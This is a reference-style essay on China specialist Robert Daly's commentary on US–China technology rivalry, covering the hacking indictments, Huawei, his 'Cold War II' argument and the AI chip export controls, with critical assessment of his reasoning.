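# Robert Daly on US–China technology competition and AI

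## Daly's career and his early comments on the technology dispute, to 2021

Robert Daly is an American specialist on China and a former diplomat who directed the Kissinger Institute on China and the United States, a research program in Washington, from 2013 to 2025. He has commented on the two countries' competition over technology for more than a decade. Much of the early dispute was about hacking. It then spread to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, and by 2026 it centered on the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Daly accepted many American complaints about Beijing's conduct from early on, and in 2022 he concluded that the two countries were in a cold war, though people who follow the debate usually place him among the defenders of contact with China.

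Four terms come up throughout the debate. *Engagement* is the American policy, dominant from the 1970s to the mid-2010s, of building trade, academic and diplomatic ties with China. *Decoupling* means deliberately cutting economic and technological ties, either generally or in chosen sectors such as semiconductors. *Export controls* are government rules that ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods, software and know-how to foreign buyers. A *China hawk* holds that the United States should weaken or contain China's power and accept high costs to do so. These positions overlap, and a person can want strict controls on a few military technologies and still oppose decoupling in general.

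### Career and institutions

Daly started his career at the United States Information Agency, which then ran American cultural programs abroad, and served as cultural exchanges officer at the embassy in Beijing. According to a witness introduction in the record of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2012), he was at the agency from 1986 to 1991, but the Wilson Center's announcement of his appointment (2013) gave the dates as 1989 to 1991. He then taught Chinese at Cornell and spent most of the 1990s working in television in China as a host, actor and writer. The Wilson Center's later biography lists the drama *Beijingers in New York* and Chinese-language versions of *Sesame Street* among his credits.

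Daly was American director of the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, run jointly by Johns Hopkins University and Nanjing University, from 2001 to 2007. He then ran the Maryland China Initiative at the University of Maryland for six years. He has interpreted for Jiang Zemin, Jimmy Carter and Henry Kissinger, and the university says he has lived in China for 12 years. He now directs the University of Maryland's program on China and the United States and, according to his ChinaFile biography, is a senior fellow at the Asia Society.

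The Kissinger Institute belonged to the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a nonpartisan research center that Congress established in 1968. The Wilson Center opened the institute in July 2008 to improve each country's understanding of the other. Its American and Chinese co-chairmen were Kissinger and Xu Kuangdi, a former mayor of Shanghai. The institute held lectures and conferences in Mandarin and surveyed opinion in both countries with a Chinese military think tank. Around 2016 the Wilson Center described the institute's mission as keeping "informed engagement" the cornerstone of relations. A later version, on the Wilson Center's page *Kissinger Institute on China and the United States*, omits the word "engagement" and refers to a China policy that serves long-term American interests.

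In 2025 the Trump administration cut the Wilson Center down to almost nothing. The president's March 14 order, *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy, Executive Order 14238* (2025), named it among seven bodies to eliminate as far as possible. A team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting task force, arrived about two weeks later. The center's leader stepped down and fellows received termination notices, Bravender (2025) reported in *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank*. About 130 employees went on leave, according to the Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*, citing the New York Times. On April 7 the Wilson Center (2025) told its supporters that it had ended its planned programs and would keep only a few fellowships to meet its legal minimum. The center still existed that September, with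 a new president, but Bravender (2025) called it "a shell of its former self" in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*.

### The hacking indictments of 2014

On May 19, 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking.

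Daly gave his view in an online discussion among specialists, ChinaFile's *Is This the Best Response to China's Cyber-Attacks?* He assumed that the five officers, or others like them, had carried out the attacks, and thought American law justified the charges. But he thought the charges would achieve nothing, because Beijing would never hand over the officers or admit that they had acted on orders. He thought Washington could expect denials and counter-accusations, along with the loss of a joint working group on cyber issues, which China had suspended at once. Daly called naming and shaming "a tactic of last resort" and suspected that the government had chosen it partly "for lack of a better idea."

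American officials were trying to distinguish spying for national security, which they treated as something all states do, from spying to help companies compete, which they treated as illegitimate. Daly doubted that this distinction mattered much in China. State-owned enterprises there earn money for the state, add to its prestige and bring in foreign technology, so the Communist Party regards their prosperity as a matter of state security. The National Security Agency's own hacking, which Edward Snowden had exposed the year before, made American lectures on the subject harder to believe and other injured countries unlikely to join the complaint.

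Daly also feared that Beijing would cancel military exchanges, which lower the risk of accidental conflict. Military contacts between the two countries had been improving, and China was due to join the Rim of the Pacific naval exercises for the first time that summer. He preferred consultation with China and with other countries, though he admitted that it would be slow and unsatisfactory.

Other contributors to the ChinaFile discussion challenged both parts of Daly's argument. One agreed that the indictment was a blunt instrument but wanted a more damaging response, such as a civil suit, perhaps in Hong Kong or Singapore, against the Chinese companies that used the stolen information. A judgment could expose their foreign assets to seizure and complicate their stock listings. Another pointed out that the charges left Washington room to escalate, and doubted that the suspended working group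 was much of a loss, since it had probably been making little progress. That doubt was awkward for Daly, whose alternative depended on talks.

Formal negotiations, which had begun only in 2013, did stop in 2014. RAND, the policy research organization, attributes this to China's anger over the indictment. Daly deserves limited credit for foreseeing it, because the talks had already stopped when he wrote. His larger claim, that consultation would work better than public accusation, is harder to judge. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. They negotiated that agreement, but only after the indictments and an American threat of sanctions, so both sides of the 2014 argument can cite it as evidence.

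### The trade war and Huawei

The Trump administration began putting tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, partly in response to what it called forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft. Negotiators met in Washington at the end of January 2019 to seek a settlement.

In *Robert Daly on U.S.-China Talks and Tensions (BBC World News)*, posted by the Wilson Center in 2019, Daly said that the United States was demanding "structural changes" that amounted to asking the Communist Party to "change its mode of governance," and that this would not happen. His view follows from what he had written about state-owned enterprises five years earlier. China can buy more soybeans without changing how it is run, but the Party would lose some of its main means of steering the economy if it gave up industrial subsidies and the direction of state companies.

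The first trade agreement, signed in January 2020, fits this remark fairly well. China promised larger purchases and made commitments on intellectual property and technology transfer, but the agreement largely did not address subsidies and state-owned enterprises. The remark does not by itself favor any policy, however. A China hawk could fully agree with it and conclude that, if the Party will not change, the United States should decouple rather than keep bargaining.

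Daly had a more concrete case in Huawei. Canadian police arrested the company's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China then detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. In September 2021 Meng admitted to making false statements and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case on conditions, according to the Justice Department's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution*. China freed the two men at once, as DW reported in *Huawei's Meng leaves Canada after US deal* (2021).

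Daly and Christopher Sands, then head of the Wilson Center's Canada Institute, wrote about the release in *How Meng Wanzhou's release can still be a big win for Canada*. They considered the fraud case solid but the decision to have her detained a mistake. They wrote that it made her a martyr in China and supported Beijing's claim that American law is a tool of American power, and that Donald Trump had made matters worse by suggesting that he might intervene in the case to get a trade deal. Above all, they argued, the arrest did nothing to restrain Huawei, whereas the Commerce Department's Entity List did. The list is a register of foreign organizations to which American suppliers may not sell controlled products without a license.

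Washington had put Huawei on that list in May 2019. A year later it extended the restriction to foreign companies, requiring American approval for anyone using American chipmaking equipment to produce covered goods for Huawei, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *Beijing Suffers Major Loss from Its Hostage Diplomacy*. Daly was thus crediting an export control with results that a prosecution had failed to produce. This doesn't fit the usual picture of him as an advocate of engagement with China, although saying that a control worked against one company is not a recommendation to use controls widely.

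Hawks in the Senate saw the release differently. Tom Cotton called it a surrender that would encourage Beijing to take more hostages, and Marco Rubio said it cast doubt on President Biden's willingness to confront Huawei. Both statements appear in the South China Morning Post's *Meng Wanzhou's shock release may not improve China's relationships with US*, which also quotes Daly, who shared much of the senators' diagnosis. He said the speed of the exchange proved that the two Canadians had been "hostages, plain and simple," and he expected Beijing to take Meng's return as a vindication of the tactic. He disagreed with the senators over whether holding her longer would have gained the United States anything. Cotton's argument about deterrence has some force even if Daly and Sands were right that the original arrest was a blunder, because giving way after a hostage-taking can reward it whatever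 the merits of the arrest.

### Testimony to Congress

Daly has testified before Congress at least three times, in 2012, 2015 and 2026. All three hearings concerned Chinese influence in the United States, especially in education, and he said little about technology until the third.

The 2012 hearing, before a House subcommittee, was mostly about Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centers that the Chinese government funded on foreign campuses. Daly testified with three witnesses who wanted a much harder line than he did. One of them, Greg Autry, co-author of the book *Death by China*, proposed keeping Chinese internet companies out of the American market and American capital markets because China blocked Facebook and obstructed Google. His proposal amounted to decoupling in one sector, years before the word was common in Washington. Answering the same question, Daly said the United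 States should keep pressing China to stop blocking American broadcasts and websites.

Daly had already told the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, that he would not close the Confucius Institutes even if China refused to admit American cultural centers. Rohrabacher asked why China would admit them in that case. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee transcript, Daly gave no real answer beyond saying he was confident that an open society can recognize propaganda and gains more by staying open. When Rohrabacher complained that Chinese graduate students were taking home knowledge useful for weapons, Daly did not address the point.

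In *Is Academic Freedom Threatened by China's Influence on U.S. Universities?*, Daly (2015) made a fuller case for engagement with safeguards. He argued that American universities had come to depend on Chinese tuition fees, and that their fear of losing the money gave Beijing leverage. He wanted agreements with Chinese universities to be public and to let either side leave if its standards of academic freedom suffered, and he wanted faculty to vote on joint projects. He mentioned technology only in passing, describing universities as the foundation of American technological strength and therefore important to both competition and cooperation with China.

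That passing remark had become the center of Daly's argument by March 12, 2026, when he appeared before the Senate education committee. In *The Campus Influence Debate and American Security*, Daly (2026) told senators that China led the world in 5G, biotechnology, automation and shipbuilding, among other fields, and was "neck-and-neck" with the United States in AI and quantum technologies. He gave no measurement for the AI comparison. He said China had stolen a great deal of intellectual property and was still doing so, but that there was no evidence theft was the main reason for its progress. He gave more weight to investment, new universities, state support for companies and a large population eager for scientific education.

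If that account is right, guarding laboratories more closely will do little to preserve an American lead. Daly's remedy was more research funding and more talent. He cited figures from the American Association for the Advancement of Science showing that China's research spending had grown by an average of 14 percent a year over the past decade, against 3.7 percent for the United States. The American share of the world total had fallen to 29 percent, and China's had risen to 28. If both growth rates held, China would overtake the United States within about a year of those figures. New enrollments of international students at American colleges had also dropped by 17 percent in 2025/26. Daly considered this a serious loss because immigrants account for 40 percent of the Nobel prizes that Americans have won in chemistry, medicine and physics since 2000.

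He told the senators that suspicion of the Communist Party on campus was reasonable and even essential, but that there was little evidence of actual harm. No court had convicted a university person of espionage for China, though there had been cases of fraud and of undisclosed links to Chinese military universities. Counting convictions leaves out whatever investigators missed or could not prove. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, described Daly as the "most sanguine" of the three witnesses. Its account also includes the concern that Beijing can put pressure on the families of students who have done nothing wrong, which a count of convictions would not capture.

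In 2021 Daly credited the Entity List with reining in Huawei. In 2026 he criticized Washington's priorities, saying it had become alarmed about Huawei and Confucius Institutes at around the same time, and that the institutes were gone but the United States still had no company able to compete with Huawei.

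## 2022: why Daly concluded that a cold war had begun

Until 2022, Daly mostly commented on one dispute at a time. On March 10, 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, he published *China and the United States*, an essay on the relationship as a whole, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Daly (2022) concluded that the two countries were in a cold war, a label "which I believed was dangerous one year ago, now seems inevitable." He meant it as a description, not a recommendation, and wrote that no sane person in either country wanted to go down this road. He called the rivalry *Cold War II*, pronounced with the same stresses as World War II, as a reminder of the destruction it could cause if it turned into fighting.

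### Why he set the usual objections aside

Most specialists had resisted calling US–China competition a cold war. In a Texas National Security Review roundtable on the question, most contributors' immediate reaction was to reject the comparison as misleading or overwrought.

Daly described two common reasons for avoiding the term "cold war". One is that China is a stronger rival than the Soviet Union ever was, with a vast consumer market, more trade than any other country and money to spend abroad. Americans who hear "cold war" may therefore wrongly expect the methods that worked against Moscow to work again. The other is that commerce, institutions and personal ties connect the United States and China, whereas Americans and Soviets had little to do with each other. Daly considered both points "well taken". He also worried that loose talk of war, even as a metaphor, builds support for bigger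 military budgets and makes policymakers forget what diplomacy can do.

Daly didn't refute any of this. He argued that the media and the public decide which phrases catch on, and that they were choosing "cold war." He also argued that both governments were already acting on cold war assumptions while rejecting the term. Kissinger had said in 2019 that the two countries were in the foothills of a cold war, and Daly now placed them near the summit. A phrase's popularity is poor evidence of its accuracy, so his case depends on what the two governments were doing.

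### His six grounds

Daly's broadest reason was that the United States and China were competing to shape the world's security arrangements, trade and financial systems, and norms, as well as the development, marketing and regulation of technology. Neither country expected to dominate as the United States had between 1991 and 2011, but each wanted as much influence as it could get and meant to prevent the other from dominating.

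He also pointed to China's military build-up, which he believed was aimed at eventual parity. He thought Americans were in a weak position to complain about it, since their country spent more on its military than any other and had close to 800 bases in 70 countries. But he thought they would be foolish to ignore China's growing nuclear forces, its militarized islands in the South China Sea, its cyberattacks and its theft of American military technology. He expected a return to mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it.

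Daly cited polls from 2021 as evidence of mutual distrust. In them, 76 percent of Americans had a negative opinion of China and at least 62 percent of Chinese had a negative opinion of the United States. The Chinese figure is less reliable. It comes from a survey of internet users by the Carter Center and the polling company RIWI, according to *Beijing and Washington Must Take Seriously Domestic Perceptions of Each Other* (Wong, 2022), which also mentions a Global Times survey that put the figure at 96 percent. A gap that wide suggests the result depends heavily on who asks and how. Later polling supports Daly's general point. In the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults in the winter of 2025–26, 73 percent called the United States a threat to China's security.

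Daly's most important reason was that hostility was becoming "an organizing principle" in both societies. In China, he cited Document 9, a 2013 Party communiqué that banned the promotion of constitutional democracy, universal values and Western-style journalism. Xi later enforced this opposition to the West through Party cells in companies, universities and the media. In the United States, Daly cited the 2017 National Security Strategy, a Justice Department program against Chinese espionage that had just ended, 243 bills in Congress and a new China center at the CIA. He thought Americans were more mobilized against Chinese influence operations than they had ever been against Soviet ones.

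Daly had apparently used a stricter test before. In The China Project's *The morality of U.S.-China policy*, podcast host Kaiser Kuo recalled that Daly had said around 2020 that a cold war would exist once hostility was the *primary* organizing principle in each country. The essay's argument does not meet that test. In it, Daly even suggested that managing the rivalry might not be the greatest challenge the United States faced.

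Another reason was that he thought the two governments had incompatible theories of what people need. Americans still professed individual rights and political pluralism, while Xi, judging by his actions, believed that people should be satisfied with material security, family and recreation, and should leave politics to a supposedly benevolent elite. His last reason was that both countries were gathering partners against each other. (The essay has "China and Russia" here, apparently a slip for China and the United States.) President Biden was courting allies, and on February 4 Xi and Vladimir Putin had declared a bond "without limits."

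Daly wrote, "If this isn't a Cold War, the term has no meaning." The six grounds describe a deep and general rivalry, but they don't fully explain why he changed his mind. Document 9 was nine years old and the National Security Strategy more than four, and he dated the start of Cold War II to 2012. He knew all this when he still thought the label dangerous. The newer evidence was the war in Ukraine, the pact with Putin and Biden's decision to keep Donald Trump's view of China. Biden's decision may be the most telling, because it showed that the change in Washington would outlast one president.

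Trump's and Biden's officials called the rivalry *strategic competition*, meaning a long contest over power, technology and international rules. Daly agreed about the stakes but thought that talk of managing a competition left too much out. In a Wilson Center interview in spring 2024, he said the two countries were in a cold war because neither wanted to fight but each was "determined to prevail globally" on every measure of power, using any method except war. He said people who saw only a competition to manage would be constantly "whipsawed," since each government kept sending envoys while it escalated.

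### How Cold War II differs from the first

Daly did not expect a repeat of the contest with the Soviet Union. Other countries had more power and experience than in the 1950s, so neither rival could hope for complete victory and blocs would be harder to form. Many governments had lived through one cold war and would recognize the propaganda. Both rivals also had weaknesses at home, including political polarization in the United States and debt, an aging population and water shortages in China. Any of these might force a government to focus on domestic problems, though Daly admitted that weakness could also tempt leaders to act aggressively.

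Daly expected the legacy of 40 years of engagement to "put a floor under mutual hostility," because Chinese and Americans had come to know and like each other too well to hate each other. The Carter Center's later survey gives some reason to doubt this. Only 29 percent of respondents thought the two countries had common interests in education, and 40 percent, the largest group, wanted Beijing to match American visa restrictions. Far more saw common interests in trade (75 percent) and technological innovation (68 percent), the fields in which the governments were fighting hardest.

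The biggest difference, in Daly's view, was the number of other upheavals happening at once, including global warming, the loss of biodiversity and the spread of pathogens. These would use up money and attention and push both countries to compromise. His list also included new technologies, such as synthetic biology and genetic engineering. The essay appeared eight months before the release of ChatGPT and did not mention AI. His emphasis soon changed. In the Wilson Center's *On the Horizon 2023*, he and his colleague Rui Zhong expected the new cold war to "be contested primarily on the grounds of technology and geo-economics," and they cited the October 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China as a clear sign.

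### A play for time

Daly thought that Cold War II might not be winnable but could end. It would end when one or both countries stopped seeing the other as a major threat, either because the opponent's abilities and intentions had changed or because a country had come to see its own interests differently. He therefore called a cold war "a play for time," meaning time for such a change to happen. If either side came to believe it had run out of time, the war would turn hot.

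This aim is more modest than victory, and it gives both governments a reason to avoid a crisis even when they can't solve a dispute. But waiting helps only if things improve in the meantime. Daly expected each country to spend that time trying to change the other through negotiation, trade, cultural influence and covert action, and he predicted that most of these efforts would increase enmity. He gave no reason to think that the helpful changes would come before the harmful ones.

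Daly's one recommendation was that both countries manage the rivalry within a framework that promotes joint work on climate change, pandemics, technological disruption and economic injustice. Earlier in the essay, he had written that the relationship had no bright spots and that the two countries had already failed to cooperate against acknowledged threats to the planet. He did not explain what would make them do better. He also described technology both as something the two countries compete to control and as a shared danger, but did not say how to tell which technologies belong in which category.

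### The Faith & Law lecture

On June 24, 2022, Daly, a lifelong Catholic, spoke about how Americans should behave in such a contest to Faith & Law, a Washington group for Christians who work in policy. According to the Consortium of Christian Study Centers' announcement of the talk, *Is Our Foreign Policy Good?* (2022), he wanted to ask why Americans turn frictions with China into a battle between good and evil, and how they could argue convincingly against Communist Party rule in a world that does not regard the United States as a moral example.

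In the transcript in The China Project, Daly first said that every nation's virtue is limited, because governments put their own citizens' lives and jobs ahead of foreigners', a ranking that no religious morality supports. He therefore thought Americans should ask why China wants what it wants before asking what they want China to do. His mother-in-law, then approaching 90, was the daughter of an illiterate blacksmith. She was born into what he called medieval poverty and had lived to see China acquire the world's largest middle class. He thought it natural for a country with that history to want influence and secure borders, and he saw nothing malign in the wish itself.

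He objected to what the Chinese government would do with the influence. He said China was using its wealth to make illiberal practices look legitimate, and was moving "from authoritarianism to techno-totalitarianism" and finding ways to spread it. "And yeah, that's a fight," he said. This part of the lecture fits least well with his reputation as a defender of engagement. He did not define techno-totalitarianism or list the technologies he had in mind, so it is hard to tell which Chinese exports or standards he would have opposed. He also doubted American motives, and wished he could tell Chinese friends with complete conviction that Americans cared about their principles and not merely about staying number one.

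Most of his other advice was about restraint. He said Americans should be clear about the moral difference between a freer and a less free world, but should not over-moralize, because demagogues exploit talk of good and evil and because such talk had encouraged violence against Asian Americans. He also warned against over-militarizing, complaining that Congress could always find money for bombers while the country seemed unable to sign a free trade agreement or hire more diplomats. He thought the new military partnerships were out of proportion to everything else, though he did not call them wrong in themselves. He also asked Americans to listen to other countries' judgments, including those about the United States.

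Daly asked whether a country may, short of armed conflict, "deliberately harm the well-being of one fifth of humankind." He said that policies to slow China's growth or stir up unrest do this. He did not answer the question, but suggested that someone develop a doctrine of just cold war, modeled on the Catholic doctrine of just war. The Catholic doctrine requires a just cause, a declaration by a lawful authority, a good intention, the failure of other means, a reasonable chance of success and proportionate methods.

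Some of these conditions are hard to apply to a cold war. Nobody has declared Cold War II, and both governments deny that they are waging it. A reasonable chance of success is also hard to judge in a contest that Daly thought might be unwinnable, unless success means only keeping the peace until something changes. The condition of proportion is more useful because it requires policymakers to compare the harm a measure does to ordinary Chinese people with the danger it prevents, although Daly offered no way to measure either.

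### Does the label help bring the cold war about?

The Jamestown Foundation's *The New Cold War that Threatens to Turn Hot* quotes Tao Wenzhao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who warned that if Washington treated China as its main strategic competitor, it would keep escalating until the misjudgment became "a self-fulfilling prophecy." The American political scientist Joseph Nye raised a similar concern in The Strategist's *China and America are not destined for war* (2023), but he was writing about the belief that conflict is inevitable, a stronger claim than Daly's.

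Daly's main reply was that he was only describing what already existed, and he has some evidence for this. Biden and his secretary of state, Antony Blinken, repeatedly said they did not want a cold war, and Beijing said the same, yet relations continued to get worse. Daly also thought the label was useful, and he later told Kuo that it creates "urgency and focus" if people frame it properly.

But calling the relationship a cold war can still affect the relationship. In the 2024 interview, Daly said that the cold war was not yet "full blown," partly because it was not "sufficiently deeply socialized," meaning the idea had not sunk in widely enough. If a full cold war depends partly on public belief, an expert who persuades people that they are in one helps to bring it about. Daly's condition about proper framing does not remove this problem, since he had written himself that experts don't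 control how such phrases spread.

### Does economic interdependence refute it?

In an endnote to the *Bulletin* essay, Daly accepted that US–China trade remained high and that American investment in China was growing. In an article that January (Fortune 2022), the analyst Ali Wyne, who opposed the cold war comparison, had noted that foreign investment in Chinese shares reached a record in 2021. Daly argued that both countries were nevertheless decoupling vital industries. He wrote that economic ties had steadied the relationship from 1992 to 2012, but that security concerns now drove economic policy on both sides. He allowed that interdependence might still stabilize relations.

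This shows that trade does not rule out a cold war. In the Carter Center's survey, most respondents saw trade as a common interest, and 80 percent of those who considered the United States a threat named economics and trade as part of it. People can evidently regard the same ties as both a benefit and a danger. But Daly did not say in the endnote which industries were vital or how much decoupling would settle the matter, and heavy trade outside a few restricted sectors could last for decades.

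A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. It describes long-term rivalry in trade, technology, security and global governance, but rejects the term "new Cold War" because the two countries still compete "within a shared global framework." Daly feared in 2022 that this framework could break, with all American companies leaving China and all Chinese students leaving the United States. That has not happened, and Chinese students still make up about a quarter of the foreign students at American universities, according to the Carter Center.

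## 2022 to early 2025: chip controls, AI and the case for staying in contact

On October 7, 2022, seven months after Daly wrote that a cold war had begun, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, Daly discussed with Kaiser Kuo on a podcast whether the restrictions were justified. After that, he spoke less about chips than about what Americans could still learn by staying in contact with China.

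### What the controls covered

The rule limited China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a summary for international lawyers. A chip needed a license if it passed thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The thresholds covered Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training.

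The rule also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories need to make their own advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the restrictions began at the 16- and 14-nanometer generation. These figures are industry labels, and lower numbers mean newer, denser chips. Americans needed a license to help factories making chips at that level or beyond. Foreign companies also needed one to make the restricted chips for China using American technology. An export-control analyst told The Wire China, an online magazine, that the rules were narrowly targeted in one sense, since they didn't affect most chips, but were still a paradigm shift in American policy.

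The Commerce Department's official reason was that China was using such chips to build weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and carry out surveillance that violates human rights. Officials also described an aim broader than the military one. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the rules a defensive strategy "to prevent China from getting to the next step," as CSIS's *Seismic Shift* reports. A rule meant only to keep chips out of weapons can stop expanding once it covers the chips that weapons need, but preserving a lead requires updating the rule whenever the technology changes.

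The rules kept changing. In August 2023, Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. Nvidia had designed the A800 for Chinese customers, with the A100's computing power but a slower data connection that put it just outside the limits on chip exports. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed threshold, which brought the A800 under the controls, and required licenses for more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, along with more types of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended licensing to most of the world and, for the first time, to the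 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models.

### Daly's view of the controls

In the conversation with Kuo that The China Project published on October 12, 2023, Daly described the controls as a response to a remark attributed to Lenin, that capitalists will sell the rope used to hang them. He said Washington was refusing to sell technology that China could use to target Americans. He thought most Americans would understand and approve of this logic, but he called it "inherently absolute" and "expansive." He didn't elaborate, but most technologies that make a country richer can also help its army, so the reason for withholding one chip usually applies to the next one too.

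The Commerce Department expanded the rule five days later and kept expanding it for the rest of Biden's term. That fits Daly's description, although some of the expansion has a less troubling explanation. The 2023 changes mostly closed a gap that had let Nvidia get around the controls with a small redesign. The January 2025 rule is better evidence for that description because it also covered countries that nobody regarded as military rivals.

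Daly used AI as an example of the harm the controls might do. He listed the benefits people expected from it, including water-saving irrigation, better education and cures for cancer, and said the United States had told the Chinese people that these were "not for you if we can help it." The remark relates to his 2022 question about deliberately harming the Chinese people.

His tentative answer distinguishes doing harm from declining to help. Preventing China from moving from 50-nanometer to 2-nanometer chips, he said, is not like denying people penicillin or poisoning their wells. He could imagine a doctrine under which a country does "no direct harm to the welfare of another people" but need not aid their further development if there is good reason to think that doing so could be fatal to itself. He called this a possible beginning and wasn't sure the threat was serious enough to justify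 it.

The distinction between declining to help China and obstructing it works best for a simple refusal to sell. The 2022 rule went further because it also stopped companies in other countries from selling, and in 2023 the United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of their own chipmaking equipment. Organizing other suppliers to refuse is closer to obstruction. Daly's 50-nanometer figure made China look further behind than it was, because its largest chipmaker had been producing 14-nanometer chips since 2019.

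Daly thought Americans should settle how great the threat was before arguing about any of this. He complained that Washington was again imagining the worst plausible outcome and then treating every measure against it as necessary, a habit from the years after September 11 that he associated with Vice President Dick Cheney. He told Kuo that most of the hawks' major concerns about China were real, but that the hawks lacked context and balance.

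In a Wilson Center video recorded in January 2025, about a week into Trump's second term, Daly called the threat from China real but "overstated" and probably not existential. By his own test, withholding technology is justified only when the danger is mortal, so broad controls are hard to defend if he is right about the threat. He did not draw that conclusion, and he never said which of the chip rules he would keep. A narrow ban on chips for weapons could still pass the test, because a particular weapon can be deadly even if the country that builds it does not threaten America's existence.

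Other critics of the controls had a more practical objection. *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), from CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, argues that cutting off the chips gave up long-term American influence over Chinese AI and pushed China toward making its own chips. Daly did not make this argument in his conversation with Kuo, but he later returned from China with some evidence for it.

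### Decoupling

Daly spent about three weeks in China in the autumn of 2024, his first trip there since the pandemic. In the Wilson Center interview *China-US Relations* (November 21, 2024), he said that people there worried most about the trade war and American limits on advanced computing and chips, and were "quite fearful" about the limits. China had been reducing its dependence on the United States, as the United States had on China, and was trying to make its economy able to withstand sanctions by finding other suppliers and new markets. The fear suggests that the controls were hurting China, though its preparations may keep the effect from lasting.

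Daly (2025) gave his fullest statement on decoupling in *One Mountain, Two Tigers*, a short essay from the same winter. He argued that politics was pushing the two countries toward a world divided into two orders, because each government wanted the international system to resemble its own form of government. But their economies were so closely connected that neither could harm the other without hurting itself, which pointed to "cautious but continued engagement." He described partial decoupling, to reduce particular vulnerabilities, as something both countries were already doing, and did not object to it. He thought complete separation was impossible short of war, partly because allies would not join in isolating either country.

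Events in the chip dispute support the point about mutual harm. As the essay notes, China was the largest producer or processor of older types of chips and of rare earths, and it had begun to use its position in minerals. On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington announced its new restrictions, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. The claim about allies needs qualifying, because although they did not isolate China, the Dutch and Japanese restrictions show that they would help cut it off in one important sector. The general difficulty of decoupling is therefore weak evidence of whether chip controls can work.

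### What contact is for

Daly defended continued contact with China, mainly as a source of knowledge, but did not want to bring back the old policy of engagement. According to a student's summary of a lecture he gave in January 2024 (Sheth, in *All Eyes on China*), he said that the era of engagement was over and that relations could get worse without diligent diplomacy.

He gave his own career as an example, telling Kuo that at the American embassy he had looked at China "as a studied object," and that working in Chinese television, with Chinese bosses, gave him insights he would not otherwise have had. By October 2023 he no longer had that inside view. He told The Wire China, in an interview reprinted in China Heritage's *The Other China* (2023), that he used to see the world from inside the Chinese fish tank and now looked at it through a telescope. Friends returning from China told him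 that people were more frightened than after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. Daly said he couldn't tell from Washington how much of this was true.

On his 2024 trip, Daly found that a belief in American decline had spread well beyond people who repeat propaganda, to Chinese who think carefully about the United States. In the January 2025 video, he reported that people were probably unhappier with their government than at any time since 1979 but were prepared to put up with it, and that he saw nothing like the seeds of revolution. He admitted that this was anecdotal, since China has no free elections or reliable polls to check it against. In his 2022 lecture, he had said that people in Washington were asking whether to exploit economic trouble to bring down the Communist Party. What he heard in China suggests that hardship alone would not bring down the Party.

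For Daly, the main danger of losing contact is that Americans will reduce China to the Party, and the Party to Xi Jinping. He told The Wire China that Xi represented one strand in a braid. Liberal internationalists were another, just as Chinese and possibly as numerous, and they had not gone away. A policymaker unaware of them may assume that China's present course is permanent. Daly acknowledged that nobody knows how strong each strand is, so the argument is a reason to keep studying China but doesn't show that the country will become more liberal.

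Students mattered to him because they become the next generation of experts. In October 2024 he wrote the introduction to a volume of research by Wilson Center fellows (Myers, in *Analyzing China’s Domestic and Foreign Policies*). He wrote that most American specialists had started with the language and some fascination with the culture, and only later studied policy. He asked whether hostility could attract enough able people to the field, and whether universities could train them "not only in vigilance, but in empathy." He considered long stays in China essential to that training.

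Officials need contact for a different purpose, to find out what the other side will settle for. Daly told Kuo that this is always the real question in foreign policy, not what the other side wants, and governments usually answer it by talking. *One Mountain, Two Tigers* calls for talks on nuclear, cyber and space weapons and for ways to prevent and manage crises. It also calls for stronger deterrence, help for Taiwan's self-defense and resistance to China's efforts to legitimize illiberal practices, so Daly did not see talks as a substitute for power.

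Daly told The Wire China that exchanges had never been very good, because far more Chinese students came to the United States than Americans went to China, and the American figures included students on summer trips of a week or two. China had also become more dangerous for visitors. It had barred some foreigners from leaving and told its citizens to treat foreigners as possible spies. Daly would still have gone himself and thought almost all travelers would be safe, but he did not want anyone to take the risk on his word alone. Visitors also learn less when people are too afraid of informers to speak freely.

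Daly was less consistent about whether contact changes China. He told Kuo that making China more like the United States had never driven American policy, though President Clinton and others later predicted it. In The Wire China interview, published three days later, he said that China had been liberalizing before Xi and that "engagement was working." Both statements can be true, since a policy can have unintended good effects. But if liberalization shows that engagement worked, its reversal under Xi is evidence against engagement, or at least shows that contact could not protect the gains.

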